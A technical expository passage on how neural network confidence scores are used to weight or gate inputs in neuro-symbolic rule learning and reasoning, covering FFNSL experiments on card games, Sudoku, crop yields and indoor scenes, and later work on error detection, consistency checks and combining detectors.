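FFNSL starts with a network that can already recognise the features and a set of labelled examples, such as card tricks with known winners. It keeps only the top class for each input and weights each example by its least certain fact, as with the earlier card trick that got a weight of 81. If $W$ is the lowest confidence among the inputs, the weight is $\lfloor 100W \rfloor + 1$, where the brackets mean rounding down. The learner accepts only positive whole numbers, which is why the formula adds 1. It then looks for the set of rules $H$ with the lowest score:

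$$\text{score}(H) = \text{length}(H) + \sum_{e\ \text{unexplained by}\ H} w_e$$

For the card game there are 96 possible rules, and so $2^{96}$ possible sets of them. With no altered pictures, the learner found the correct set. Slightly shortened, it reads:

```
winner(X) :- player(X), not p1(X).
p1(X)     :- suit(1,S), suit(X,T), S != T.
p1(X)     :- rank_higher(Y,X), suit(1,S), suit(Y,S).
```

The learner invented `p1`, which means that a player loses. Players lose if they don't follow suit, or if somebody who does follow suit has a higher card.

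Cunnington and colleagues evaluated the learned rules on test examples using the true features, so the network's mistakes could affect the result only by causing the learner to find the wrong rules.

The key control repeats the learning with a weight of 10 for every example. If the confidences are informative, confidence weights should produce better rules than constant ones. Cunnington and colleagues also found that FFNSL usually did much better than random forests and neural networks trained on the same number of examples. Those comparisons don't isolate the effect of confidence, because FFNSL also used a different learner and, in most tasks, had background knowledge such as which cards outrank which.

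The control is flawed because it changes the size of the weights as well as their pattern. A confidence weight can be as high as 101, so replacing it with 10 makes rule length matter more relative to the examples. The three card rules above contain 11 atoms (single conditions or conclusions), and the penalty for that length is about the same as for leaving one trick unexplained at a weight of 10. A cleaner control would have given every example the average confidence weight.

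### How much of the weight is on correct examples

Cunnington and colleagues use a measure called the weight penalty ratio to explain when the weights help:

$$r = \frac{\text{total weight of the correct examples}}{\text{total weight of all examples}}$$

An example is correct if its facts are consistent with its label. A trick can therefore be correct even if the network misclassified a card, as long as the predicted cards give the same winner.

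Suppose 10 examples out of 100 are correct:

| Confidence on correct examples | Confidence on wrong examples | Weights | Ratio $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Ignored | 10 and 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 98 and 98 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 81 and 21 | 0.30 |

A network that is equally confident about every example gives the same ratio as constant weights, however high its confidence. In the last row, the correct examples are still a small minority but have 30 percent of the weight.

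This can be enough to change which rules the learner chooses. Suppose the true rules explain only the ten correct examples, while a rival set of the same length explains only some of the wrong ones. With constant weights, the learner chooses the rival set if it explains 11 wrong examples. With weights of 81 for correct examples and 21 for wrong ones, the rival set has to explain 39, and random errors rarely fit one set of rules that often.

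The weights multiply the odds in favour of the correct examples by 81/21, or about 3.9. If only one example in 100 is correct, the odds rise from about 0.01 to 0.04, so even good scores help little when nearly every example is wrong.

### Playing cards: high confidence in wrong cards

For the card game, Cunnington and colleagues trained a softmax network on pictures of a standard deck and gave the rule learner 104 tricks. They then replaced the pictures in a growing share of the tricks. For minor shifts, they used cards from decks with Batman Joker and Captain America designs. For major shifts, they placed cards from all three decks on a background of other standard cards, so that the network might read the background instead of the card.

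On the Captain America deck, the softmax network was right 7 percent of the time, but 96 percent of its predictions had a confidence of at least 0.95. A gate at 0.95 would have been useless, because at least 92 percent of the cards it accepted would have been wrong, even if it had accepted every correct prediction.

Weights calculated from these confidences are almost constant. If confidence varied independently from card to card, 85 percent of the fully altered tricks would get a weight between 96 and 101. Most tricks from the standard deck would get similar weights, because the network was very confident about those cards too.

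Softmax weights did no better than constant weights on any of the decks when 95 to 100 percent of the tricks were altered. The researchers repeated these runs 50 times, so this is fairly strong evidence that the softmax confidences were uninformative here. The size of the weights also seems to have mattered little in this task, since multiplying them by almost ten made no visible difference.

With the two minor shifts, the rules' accuracy stayed between about 70 and 100 percent even when more than 90 percent of the tricks were altered. When 95 percent were altered, only about five tricks in the training set had unaltered pictures, though some altered tricks were correct by luck. Since constant weights did as well as softmax weights, this robustness must come from the rule learner and its background knowledge. If the wrong tricks share no pattern, the learner is unlikely to find a better rule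 than a short one that fits all the correct tricks.

The errors can have a pattern, though. When the learner failed, it sometimes found only part of the rule. In one run where every trick had Batman Joker cards, it concluded that the highest card wins, whatever its suit.

The hardest deck had Captain America cards on the misleading background. The softmax network read nearly 60 percent of them as kings. If two players seem to have a king, neither seems to have the higher card, so the trick gives no evidence that rank matters. The true winner appeared to have the highest card in only 9 percent of the tricks, and the learner found the correct rule about rank in 24 percent of the repeats.

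The evidential network in the same experiment spread its errors more evenly over the ranks. The true winner appeared to have the highest card in 19 percent of its tricks, and the learner found the rank rule in 72 percent of the repeats. Both sets of runs used constant weights, and the evidential network had produced slightly more incorrect examples. This difference does not show up in the number of wrong examples or the weight penalty ratio. A designer would also need to check whether the network keeps repeating the same mistake, for instance by counting how often it predicts each class.

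### Sudoku grids: confidence that fell

In the Sudoku task, the system had to learn what makes a partly filled grid invalid. Cunnington and colleagues gave it 320 grids of handwritten digits, half of them valid, and rotated the digits in some of the grids by 90 degrees. They tested both 4×4 and 9×9 grids. From unrotated digits, the learner correctly learned that a grid is invalid if the same digit appears twice in a row, column or block.

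Here, softmax weights led to more accurate rules than constant weights on both sizes of grid, again over 50 repeats. The researchers altered 80 to 96 percent of the small grids and 95 to 99 percent of the full ones. The softmax network was still often confident about rotated digits, but its confidence varied more than it had on the altered cards, and the weight penalty ratio rose above that of constant weights.

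The number of inputs may have helped too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rotated digit has a 30 percent chance of getting a confidence below 0.6, and an upright one has a 1 percent chance. One digit is weak evidence of rotation, but with ten digits per grid, the lowest confidence would be below 0.6 in 97 percent of rotated grids and 10 percent of upright ones. A trick has only four cards, so taking the minimum helps less.

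NSL, the first version of the system, gave similar results. Cunnington and colleagues tested it on small Sudoku grids and on classifying 101 animals as mammals, birds or one of five other groups. They replaced each number in an animal's description, such as its number of legs, with a picture of a handwritten digit. In both tasks, confidence weights did better than a constant weight of 10 once more than about 40 percent of the examples had rotated digits. This is the only evidence from these tasks that the weights can help under a more moderate shift, and it comes from just five training sets per task.

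No weighting could produce good rules when all the information was bad. In one run where every small grid had rotated digits, FFNSL learned rules that classified every grid as invalid. One rule required only that a block contain three different cells, which is always true. Removing some background knowledge helped at shifts of 90 and 100 percent, apparently because the learner could then find alternative rules that were only partly wrong.

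### Crops and indoor scenes

The other two tasks used photographs. In the first, the network identified a plant's species and disease, and the learner had to use these and the plant's location to predict whether the harvest would be poor, moderate or strong. The photographs were real, but Cunnington and colleagues generated the harvest data. They created the shift by changing the colours of the photographs.

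The softmax network correctly identified 88 percent of the unaltered pictures but did poorly on the altered ones, and its confidence was very high on both. As one would expect, its weight penalty ratio was close to that of constant weights.

The evidential network was instead underconfident on familiar pictures. It was right 83 percent of the time, but 58 percent of its predictions had a confidence below 0.25. This does little harm to a rule learner if wrong predictions get even lower scores, and the network's weight penalty ratio was better than with constant weights. The rules were shorter but hardly more accurate.

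Cunnington and colleagues explain that, with constant weights, the learner needed more rules to reach the same accuracy despite the noise. The size of the weights may also explain this. A rule such as `yield(0) :- disease(early_blight), location(19).` contains three atoms. With a constant weight of 10, adding it is worthwhile even if it explains only one more example. If that example has a weight of 3, the gain only offsets the rule's length. Some of the evidential weights may have been this low, and a constant weight of 3 might also have shortened the rules.

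In the last task, the network recognised 67 kinds of indoor scene, and the learner sorted them into five groups, such as "store" and "home". Cunnington and colleagues blurred the pictures, changed their colours and turned them upside down. The network's accuracy fell from 87 to 11 percent, but this time its confidence fell too, even though it was not designed to measure uncertainty. They suspect that the altered pictures lay between the known scenes instead of looking completely unfamiliar, so the network split its probability among several classes.

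Confidence weights led to more accurate rules than constant weights. Each example here has one scene and one label, so learning amounts to a weighted vote for each scene the network reports. Suppose it reports "bookstore" for eight pictures. Three are real bookstores, with a confidence of 0.8, and five are offices, with a confidence of 0.4:

| Weights | Votes for "store" | Votes for "working place" |
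|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 × 10 = 30 | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| From confidence | 3 × 81 = 243 | 5 × 41 = 205 |

Only the confidence weights lead to the correct rule, that a bookstore is a store.

However, Cunnington and colleagues attribute the gain to speed. They stopped the learner after ten minutes and kept the best rules it had found. With constant weights, the learner reached this limit once 30 percent of the pictures were altered, compared with 80 percent with confidence weights. Some of the gain might therefore disappear if the learner had more time. They also ran this experiment only once, because the dataset came with a fixed split into training and test pictures.

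### Better predictions or better scores

An evidential network can improve the rules by misclassifying fewer inputs or by giving its errors lower scores. The controls separate these effects. Comparing the two networks when both use constant weights shows the effect of their predictions, and comparing confidence weights with constant weights for the same network shows the effect of its scores.

The evidential network in these experiments was EDL-GEN, which extends the method of Sensoy and colleagues by also training on artificial out-of-distribution images. The table describes the accuracy of the learned rules under heavy shift:

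| Task | Evidential instead of softmax, constant weights | Confidence instead of constant weights, evidential | Confidence instead of constant weights, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, Batman Joker | Better | Similar | Similar |
| Cards, Captain America | Similar | Better | Similar |
| Cards, standard on misleading background | Better | Similar | Similar |
| Cards, Batman Joker on misleading background | Better | Similar | Similar |
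| Cards, Captain America on misleading background | Better | Better | Similar |
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | Worse | Better | Better |
| Sudoku, 9 × 9 | Similar | Better | Better |
| Crop yield | Better | Similar, with shorter rules | Similar ratio; accuracy not compared |
| Indoor scenes | Not tested | Not tested | Better |

In the card game, the evidential network's advantage came more from better predictions than from better confidence scores. On three of the five decks, it kept its whole advantage when every example had the same weight. Cunnington and colleagues reach the same conclusion about this task.

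The small Sudoku grids show the reverse. The evidential network was more accurate on rotated digits than the softmax network, but it still produced more grids whose digits contradicted the label. Its rules were therefore worse than those from softmax with constant weights, but better with confidence weights, so the benefit came entirely from the confidence scores.

Informative weights also reduced learning time. In the card game, as the share of altered tricks grew, learning time rose more slowly with the evidential network because the learner needed fewer rounds to prove it had found the best rules.

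The evidential network is less accurate than softmax on familiar inputs. In the full Sudoku task, it read 98.6 percent of upright digits correctly, compared with 99.3 percent for softmax. The softmax version also did better when Cunnington and colleagues tested the whole system on unaltered pictures of full grids, because one wrong digit can be enough to make the answer for a grid wrong. A designer who expects mostly familiar inputs might reasonably keep softmax.

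### From weights to gates

None of these experiments tests a hard gate. A gate for rule learning could drop every example whose least confident fact falls below a threshold, which is the same as giving that example a weight of zero. This would remove the whole trick rather than leave the learner with a trick that is missing a card.

The earlier example network had a confidence of 0.65 when right and 0.55 when wrong, so a gate at 0.6 separated the two perfectly. The corresponding weights, 66 and 56, are so close that if 10 examples out of 100 are correct, the weight penalty ratio is only 0.12. A gate may therefore work even where confidence weights fail, although finding the right threshold takes labelled features.

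A score that works well for weighting can still be dangerous in a gate. The learner can recover from a confident error if the other examples outweigh it, but a gate passes the wrong fact to the reasoner. FFNSL has no protection against this after learning, because it applies its rules to the top class for each new input and ignores the confidence. NSL kept more information at this stage by converting its rules to ProbLog and passing on the probability of every digit.

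The shifts were also artificial and often extreme. The researchers compared confidence weights with constant ones mainly at shifts of 80 percent or more, where the rules had begun to fail. Each training set mixed clean examples with fully altered ones, so a score could help just by detecting which examples were altered. That is different from detecting ordinary errors, such as a misread smudged digit among clear ones. The rule sets were small, except for the long lists that map scenes or crops to labels.

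The pattern is still consistent enough to be useful. A designer could label a small sample from the intended setting and calculate the weight penalty ratio before relying on confidence weights. If the ratio is no higher than the share of correct examples, the weights do not favour correct examples over incorrect ones and are unlikely to improve the rules.

### Weights in later systems

The same group has since used confidence weights in systems that learn more at once. *Inductive Learning of Complex Knowledge from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022) presents NSIL, which trains the network and learns the rules together. For example, NSIL might learn both to read digits and to add them from pairs of digits labelled only with their sum.

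NSIL alternates between training the network under the current rules and learning new rules from weighted examples. For each combination of digits and label, it creates one example that supports the current rules and one that favours a different label. Each example's weight starts at 1 and must stay between 1 and 101. NSIL adjusts the weights using the network's confidence, which is the product of the top softmax probabilities, and the percentage of training examples with that label that the system gets wrong.

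Suppose the network reads a 3 and a 5 in a pair labelled 8, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and the system gets 40 percent of the pairs labelled 8 wrong. The error rate raises the weight of the alternative from 1 to 41, while the weight of the current reading stays at the minimum of 1. The product of the two confidences, 0.72, then adds 72 to the current reading and subtracts 72 from the alternative. The current reading ends at 73 and the alternative returns to 1, so high confidence outweighs a fairly high error rate.

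With 24,000 training pairs and no labels for individual digits, the network learned to read 98.8 percent of digits correctly, and the system found the expected rule for addition. With 240 pairs, the network read only 12.4 percent correctly. The main experiments don't include constant weights for comparison, so it is unclear how much the confidence weights contributed.

Confidence weights can also be circular, because the network learns under the current rules and can become confident by adapting to wrong ones. The error rate helps catch wrong rules when they produce wrong labels. But a reasoning shortcut produces the right labels, so the error rate is zero and the confidence can be high, in which case both count in favour of keeping the shortcut.

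*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. The agent learns a reward machine, a small diagram of the stages of a task. If the task is to fetch coffee and bring it to an office, the machine records whether the agent already has the coffee. Earlier methods for learning reward machines mostly assumed that the agent detects every event perfectly. The paper's method, Prob-IRM, learns from noisy histories and favours machines that explain them with low uncertainty. Its rule learner is ILASP, which FFNSL also used for the card game.

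Prob-IRM uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of an event from the sensor's output, rather than using a score directly as the probability. This matters when events are rare. Suppose a sensor detects 90 percent of visits to the coffee machine and gives a false alarm on 5 percent of other steps, and one step in 100 is a visit. Then only 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15 percent, of its detections are real. A learner that treated each detection as 90 percent certain would give false detections far too much weight.

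Agents using Prob-IRM did about as well as agents with handwritten reward machines, and better than a purely neural agent with memory. This is encouraging evidence that rule learners can cope with noisy detections over long sequences of events, but only indirect evidence about softmax weights, because the uncertainty comes from a model of the sensor and the agent also uses its beliefs to guide its actions.

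*The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a large vision-language model to extract the features before the system learns its rules, which reduces the amount of labelling needed. Working on the predictions in this way may well be more productive than refining the weights, because better predictions helped so much in the card game.

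### Keeping the alternatives while learning

Confidence weights can reduce the influence of a misread example, but even a better score can't recover the correct reading, because the system keeps only the top class. Other researchers therefore give the learner more than one possible reading.

Hillerström and Burghouts's system Propper learns from detection probabilities, while Popper, the system it was compared with, received only the detections above a threshold. This comparison is the closest thing to a test of a hard gate in rule learning. On everyday photographs, Popper found no rule in one of its five runs. Without that run, its average F1 score rises to 0.745, still well below Propper's. The threshold therefore caused a complete failure in one run and weaker results in the others, though the systems differed in more than their treatment of confidence.

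*ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) makes the search for rules continuous, so the learner can adjust its rules gradually to fit uncertain facts. It treats "and" as roughly the lowest of several probabilities and "or" as roughly the highest. In synthetic tests with uncertain facts and noisy labels, the system reliably found the correct rules. These tests support using probabilities during rule learning, but a real network's errors can be less random than synthetic noise, as in the example of the deck full of kings.

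*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) replaces each prediction with a conformal set of plausible labels and keeps every program that fits the examples for at least one choice of labels from those sets. Suppose a user who wants a program to recognise even digits provides a picture of an 8 with the answer "yes". If the network's top class is 3, a learner that uses only this class will reject the correct program and may learn to recognise digits below 5 instead. With the set {3, 8}, both programs remain possible, and the system can prompt the user for the answer to another picture to decide between them.

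## How errors in single features carry over to the conclusion

A softmax score applies to a single prediction, such as whether a picture shows the ten of hearts. The designer usually cares more about whether the program identifies the right winner of the card game. That also depends on how many facts the conclusion needs, whether errors in those facts occur together, and how the rules handle a missing fact.

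### From four confidences to one

In the example trick from the card game, the network reads the four cards with confidences of 0.95, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.94. Cunnington and colleagues combine them by taking the minimum, 0.80. They borrow this from fuzzy logic, where a statement joined by "and" is only as true as its least true part. But if the confidences are calibrated and the errors are independent, the probability that all four cards are right is the product:

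$$0.95 \times 0.92 \times 0.80 \times 0.94 \approx 0.66$$

The probability that all four cards are right can be no higher than the smallest of their separate probabilities, 0.80. It equals 0.80 only if the other three cards are always right whenever the least certain one is. Whether or not the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the separate chances, 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.39, so the probability that all four cards are right is between 0.61 and 0.80.

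The minimum also doesn't reflect the number of facts. Ten facts at 0.8 have the same minimum as one fact at 0.8 and nine at 1, but their products are 0.11 and 0.80. This matters less in the card game, where every trick has four cards and the weights only have to be higher for correct examples than for wrong ones.

A confidence gate on single features has the same weakness. Suppose a designer accepts features that are right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent:

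| Features the conclusion needs | Chance that all are right | Accuracy each would need for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 81% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.5% |
| 81 | 1.6% | 99.94% |

### Reading 81 digits

Small differences in accuracy become large ones over a Sudoku grid. Cunnington and colleagues' softmax network classified 99.27 percent of upright digits correctly, and their evidential network 98.61 percent. If errors are independent, the chance of classifying all 81 digits in a full grid correctly is $0.9927^{81}$, or about 55 percent, for the first network and $0.9861^{81}$, or about 32 percent, for the second. For a grid with only 30 digits filled in, the chances are 80 and 66 percent.

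This kind of estimate is close to the results from a real system. *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tests a solver on Sudoku boards made of 81 handwritten digits, with a 0 for each blank. The network read digits with 99.6 percent accuracy, so about 72 percent of boards should contain no misread digit. The system solved 67.8 percent of them. The solver couldn't revise the network's readings, so a single wrong digit could leave a puzzle with no solution.

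If errors tend to occur in the same grids, more grids can be free of them. At 99.27 percent accuracy per digit, a full grid has an average of 0.59 misread digits. Suppose the errors always come in groups of ten, because a blurred photograph spoils many digits in the same grid. Then about 94 percent of grids have no errors, although the accuracy per digit is the same.

Correlated errors are harmful when one fact is supposed to make up for a mistake in another, as with the two cameras that fail together in fog. A designer therefore can't estimate a conclusion's reliability from the accuracy of its features alone, but can measure it directly by testing complete grids, tricks or scenes.

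### When a missing fact counts as a false one

The figures above concern wrong facts. A gate also creates missing facts, and as in the card game, a rule with `not` treats a missing fact as a false one. This convention is called negation as failure. Suppose a car's program contains the rule:

```
proceed :- not pedestrian.
```

If the network detects a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.85 and the gate has a threshold of 0.9, the gate drops the detection. The program then has no evidence of a pedestrian, so the car proceeds even though, if the network is calibrated, there is an 85 percent chance that somebody is in front of the car.

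In effect, the gate makes the program treat the road as clear whenever the probability of a clear road is above 0.1. Raising the threshold to 0.95 as a precaution makes the car more dangerous, because it will miss even more pedestrians.

The logic engine in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) uses the same convention to answer questions about short texts. It answers "Yes" if it can derive the statement and "No" otherwise. For example, it derives that Felix is an animal from "Felix is a cat" and "All cats are animals". If the parsing step missed the first sentence, the engine would answer "No" to "Is Felix an animal?", and the user could not tell this from a well-founded "No". The engine answered all 25 logic questions in the paper's test correctly. Negation as failure works well when the program receives every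 relevant fact, but a gate removes some of those facts.

One remedy is to give the program an explicit way to represent not knowing:

```
proceed :- -pedestrian.
slow    :- not pedestrian, not -pedestrian.
```

`-pedestrian` means that there is no pedestrian, not just that there is no evidence of one. The system might supply this fact only when the network's probability for a pedestrian is below 0.01. At 0.85, the program receives neither `pedestrian` nor `-pedestrian`, so the car slows down, sometimes unnecessarily. Wu and Yu's robot planner treats uncertain relations similarly before it looks again.

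The designer can also pass both possibilities to the solver with the choice rule `{pedestrian; -pedestrian} = 1.` The car then proceeds in one answer set and not in the other. If the system acts only on conclusions that hold in every answer set, the car will not proceed. Following the most probable answer set would be riskier. It would stop the car when the probability of a pedestrian in front of it is 0.85, but let it drive on when that probability is 0.3.

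A simpler change is to use a lower threshold for facts that are dangerous to miss. Suppose driving at a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as stopping for nothing. If we compare expected losses as in Chow's rule, the car should stop when the probability of a pedestrian is at least 0.01.

A fact that permits the car to move, such as `green_light`, needs a high threshold because wrongly accepting it is the dangerous mistake. The right threshold therefore depends on the rules as well as the network. As a rough guide, in a rule that permits a risky action, a fact that comes after `not` needs a low threshold, and a fact without `not` needs a high one.

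This guide fails when the same fact has both roles. In the card game, the jack of hearts is evidence that player 2 followed suit and that somebody beat player 1, so wrongly accepting or wrongly withholding it can change the winner. Requiring all four cards is safer here than using any threshold.

### Which features the conclusion depends on

A conclusion can be more reliable than the facts behind it, because some mistakes don't change it. Player 2 wins the example trick. Suppose that when the network misreads a card, the true card is equally likely to be any of the 48 cards not in the trick:

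| Card | Chance it is wrong | Share of errors that change the winner | Risk of a wrong winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of hearts (player 1) | 5% | 40 of 48 | 4.2% |
| Jack of hearts (player 2) | 8% | 45 of 48 | 7.5% |
| Four of clubs (player 3) | 20% | 3 of 48 | 1.3% |
| Eight of spades (player 4) | 6% | 3 of 48 | 0.4% |

If the errors are independent, the inferred winner is correct with a probability of about 0.87, which is higher than both the product of the confidences (0.66) and their minimum (0.80). The four of clubs has the lowest confidence but hardly matters, because misreading it changes the winner only if the card is really the queen, king or ace of hearts.

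Using the same threshold for every card is therefore wasteful. A threshold of 0.9 would withhold only the four of clubs, which adds little more than one percentage point of risk, but a program that needs all four cards would then give no answer. A person with time to check only one card should check the jack of hearts, even though the network is more confident about it than about the four of clubs.

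The designer can't fix this by choosing a threshold for each player in advance, because the important cards differ from trick to trick. The system has to work out each card's influence on the conclusion after it has read the cards. The derivatives that DeepProbLog calculates measure this influence. Ranking the cards by their influence multiplied by the chance that they were misread gives a reasonable order for checking them.

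### Checking predictions against the rules

The rules can also reveal errors that confidence scores don't show. If a network reads two 7s in the same row of a valid Sudoku puzzle, at least one reading must be wrong, even if both have a confidence of 0.999.

This kind of consistency is different from checking whether a prediction stays the same when the image changes slightly. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tests such a score and finds that it detects errors less well than softmax confidence on all four datasets and in all 16 configurations of its main comparison. Among predictions with at least 0.9 confidence, the score had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.77 for the margin between the top two classes. Altering the image only compares the network's predictions with each other, and the result mostly reflects its confidence, whereas the rules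 of Sudoku contain information that the network may not have learned.

A contradiction doesn't show which prediction is wrong, though. Cornelio, Stuehmer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Where and When to Reason in Neuro-Symbolic Inference*, train a separate network to find the likely errors. Their system, NASR, solves a Sudoku puzzle in three steps:

1. A neural network proposes a complete solution.
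2. A second network, the mask predictor, marks the cells that are probably wrong, and the system erases them.
3. A symbolic solver fills in the erased cells according to the rules.

Hu and colleagues combine the first two steps. For each cell, their network outputs a digit and a flag that marks the digit as suspect. During training, the network is rewarded when removing the flagged digits makes the board more consistent. Each row, column and block without a repeated digit earns one point, and a fully consistent board earns ten more. Flagging too many cells incurs a penalty. The network learns to flag digits without labels showing which ones are wrong. The method is called abductive reflection because abduction means looking for an explanation that fits both the observations and the rules.

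They compared it with using the network's own confidence. The confidence method kept the 80 percent of cells with the highest confidence and left the rest to the solver. Both methods used the same network and solver on 1,000 boards of handwritten digits, and Hu and colleagues also varied the share of cells to keep:

| Target share of cells kept | Confidence: errors caught / boards solved (%) | Reflection: errors caught / boards solved (%) |
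|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93.2 / 77.2 | 99.3 / 95.8 |
| 80% | 82.6 / 64.3 | 99.0 / 93.5 |
| 90% | 71.1 / 52.1 | 98.9 / 91.2 |

In the same comparison, NASR caught 95.9 percent of errors and solved 82.7 percent of the boards. An older method that searches for the inconsistent cells by repeatedly querying the solver did not finish within an hour.

These results are strong evidence that confidence was the worse error detector here. At the 80 percent setting, it did no better than the simple system, which passed every digit it read to the solver and solved 67.8 percent of the boards. Catching most of the errors isn't enough, because a single missed error can spoil the board. If a proposed solution contains five errors and the detector catches each one independently, the chance of catching all five is 38 percent for confidence, 81 percent for NASR and 95 percent for reflection.

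Hu and colleagues also show how confidence can point to the wrong cell. In some training solutions, a 7 in the top left corner appeared with a 4 in the third row and third column. When the network made a mistake in the latter cell, its confidence in the corner cell fell too, although no Sudoku rule links those two digits in this way.

However, the comparison is weaker evidence about ordinary softmax gates than it appears. The confidence scores came from a network that had to guess the complete solution, including the blank cells, so a cell could have low confidence because the puzzle was hard, even if every handwritten digit was clear. The two methods also may not have flagged the same number of cells, because the confidence method kept a fixed share while the reflection method was only penalized for straying from the target.

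Withholding more cells helped in this task, whereas a strict threshold on object boxes seriously hurt performance on CLEVR. This is because Sudoku rules can usually restore a missing digit, but the rules for a visual question can't restore an object that the detector has discarded. Rules also correct few errors when they rule out few possibilities. Cornelio and colleagues tested NASR on relations between objects in photographs, using simple rules about which types of object can take part in each relation. NASR corrected most of the errors that these rules could correct, but the overall improvement was only 1 to 2 percent.

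Some errors, such as reasoning shortcuts, are consistent with every rule. If a network reads every 1 in a Sudoku puzzle as a 7 and every 7 as a 1, the solver will return a valid solution with the two digits swapped throughout.

### Combining several networks

Consistency can also show which of several networks to trust. In *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025) tested six object detectors on 15 sets of pictures with mixed weather. Each detector had been trained on simulated aerial pictures with a different weather condition, such as rain or fog.

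For each detector, the system learns rules that flag likely errors. It then decides which detectors to trust for which classes, so it might trust one for vehicles but not for pedestrians. The system tries to label as many objects as possible while keeping conflicts, where one object receives two different classes, below a limit. Confidence has only a small role. If an object still has several possible labels, the system takes the one from the most confident detector.

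This method had the highest F1 score on all 15 test sets, on average about 14 percent higher than the best single detector. On one of the hardest sets, it scored 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the best detector and 0.05 for a majority vote. Removing the confidence tie-breaker made no difference to the exact version of the method, but it lowered the F1 score of a faster, approximate version by 10 to 17 percent. Confidence therefore helped when the search for a consistent answer was less thorough, but the study didn't compare the method with a confidence gate.

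The follow-up, *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026), makes the consistency method's advantage over voting look less general. It used newer detectors and compared the method with several kinds of majority vote. On ordinary test pictures, the best vote did about as well as the consistency method, with F1 scores within 0.005 of each other. The consistency method did better when the researchers made a minority of the detectors agree on wrong labels. With 90 percent of those detectors' labels changed, the consistency method scored 0.42 and a plurality vote scored 0.35.

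A majority vote is vulnerable to errors that detectors share, because it counts their agreement as evidence whatever the cause. Suppose three detectors are each right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time, but if they always fail on the same pictures, it is right only 80 percent of the time. The consistency method can exclude all of a detector's predictions for a class when they cause too many conflicts elsewhere.

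Both studies probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The researchers used the objects' true positions to decide which detections referred to the same object, and the follow-up removed detections that matched no real object. A deployed system wouldn't know the true positions and would also have to handle false detections.

A related problem affects the common practice of sampling several answers from one language model and taking the most frequent. In all ten comparisons in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), turning on a model's reasoning mode made two wrong answers more likely to coincide, so agreement became weaker evidence that an answer was right. Across 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, no scheme for weighting the votes by confidence reliably beat a plain majority vote.

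The main reason is that the weights rarely changed the outcome. Weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5 percent of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right only 56.3 percent of the time. These results come from sampled text answers rather than softmax scores for visual features, but they are a useful warning that a score can separate right answers from wrong ones on average and still barely change the system's decisions.

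### Finding a weak answer without being able to fix it

Sadhu and colleagues encountered this limit when they built a question-answering system for a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer. Their system sends arithmetic, algebra and logic questions to symbolic solvers and word problems to a small language model. They developed it in stages and tested it on 100 questions, three times each.

At one stage before it had a logic engine, the system answered 70.7 percent of the questions correctly. Sadhu and colleagues then added a calibrator to identify answers with low confidence. They describe its flags as accurate but give no error rate. Accuracy stayed at 70.7 percent because the system had no better way to answer the flagged questions.

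Two other changes raised the accuracy to 99.0 percent. The new logic engine increased the score on logic questions from 64 to 100 percent, which added 9 points overall. The second change gave the language model up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) for each word problem instead of 30, and prompted it to reason step by step. This increased its score on those problems from 18.7 to 96 percent and added another 19 points overall.

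Automatic correction can also introduce errors. In an earlier attempt, Sadhu and colleagues added a step that extracts a number from a long or badly formatted answer. It helped with word problems, but when they also applied it to logic questions, it replaced some yes-or-no answers with numbers from the model's reasoning. Accuracy on those questions fell from 64 to 36.7 percent and recovered when they restricted the step to numerical questions.

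Flagging weak answers could still be useful despite the calibrator's result. Sadhu and colleagues counted correct answers over all the questions, so withholding a wrong answer couldn't raise the score. Just before they added the calibrator, the system got 212 of 300 trials right. A perfect calibrator that could abstain would have let those 212 answers through and withheld the other 88, so every answer the user received would have been correct. But 43 of the 88 failures were timeouts or answers that the system couldn't read, which it could have detected without a confidence score.
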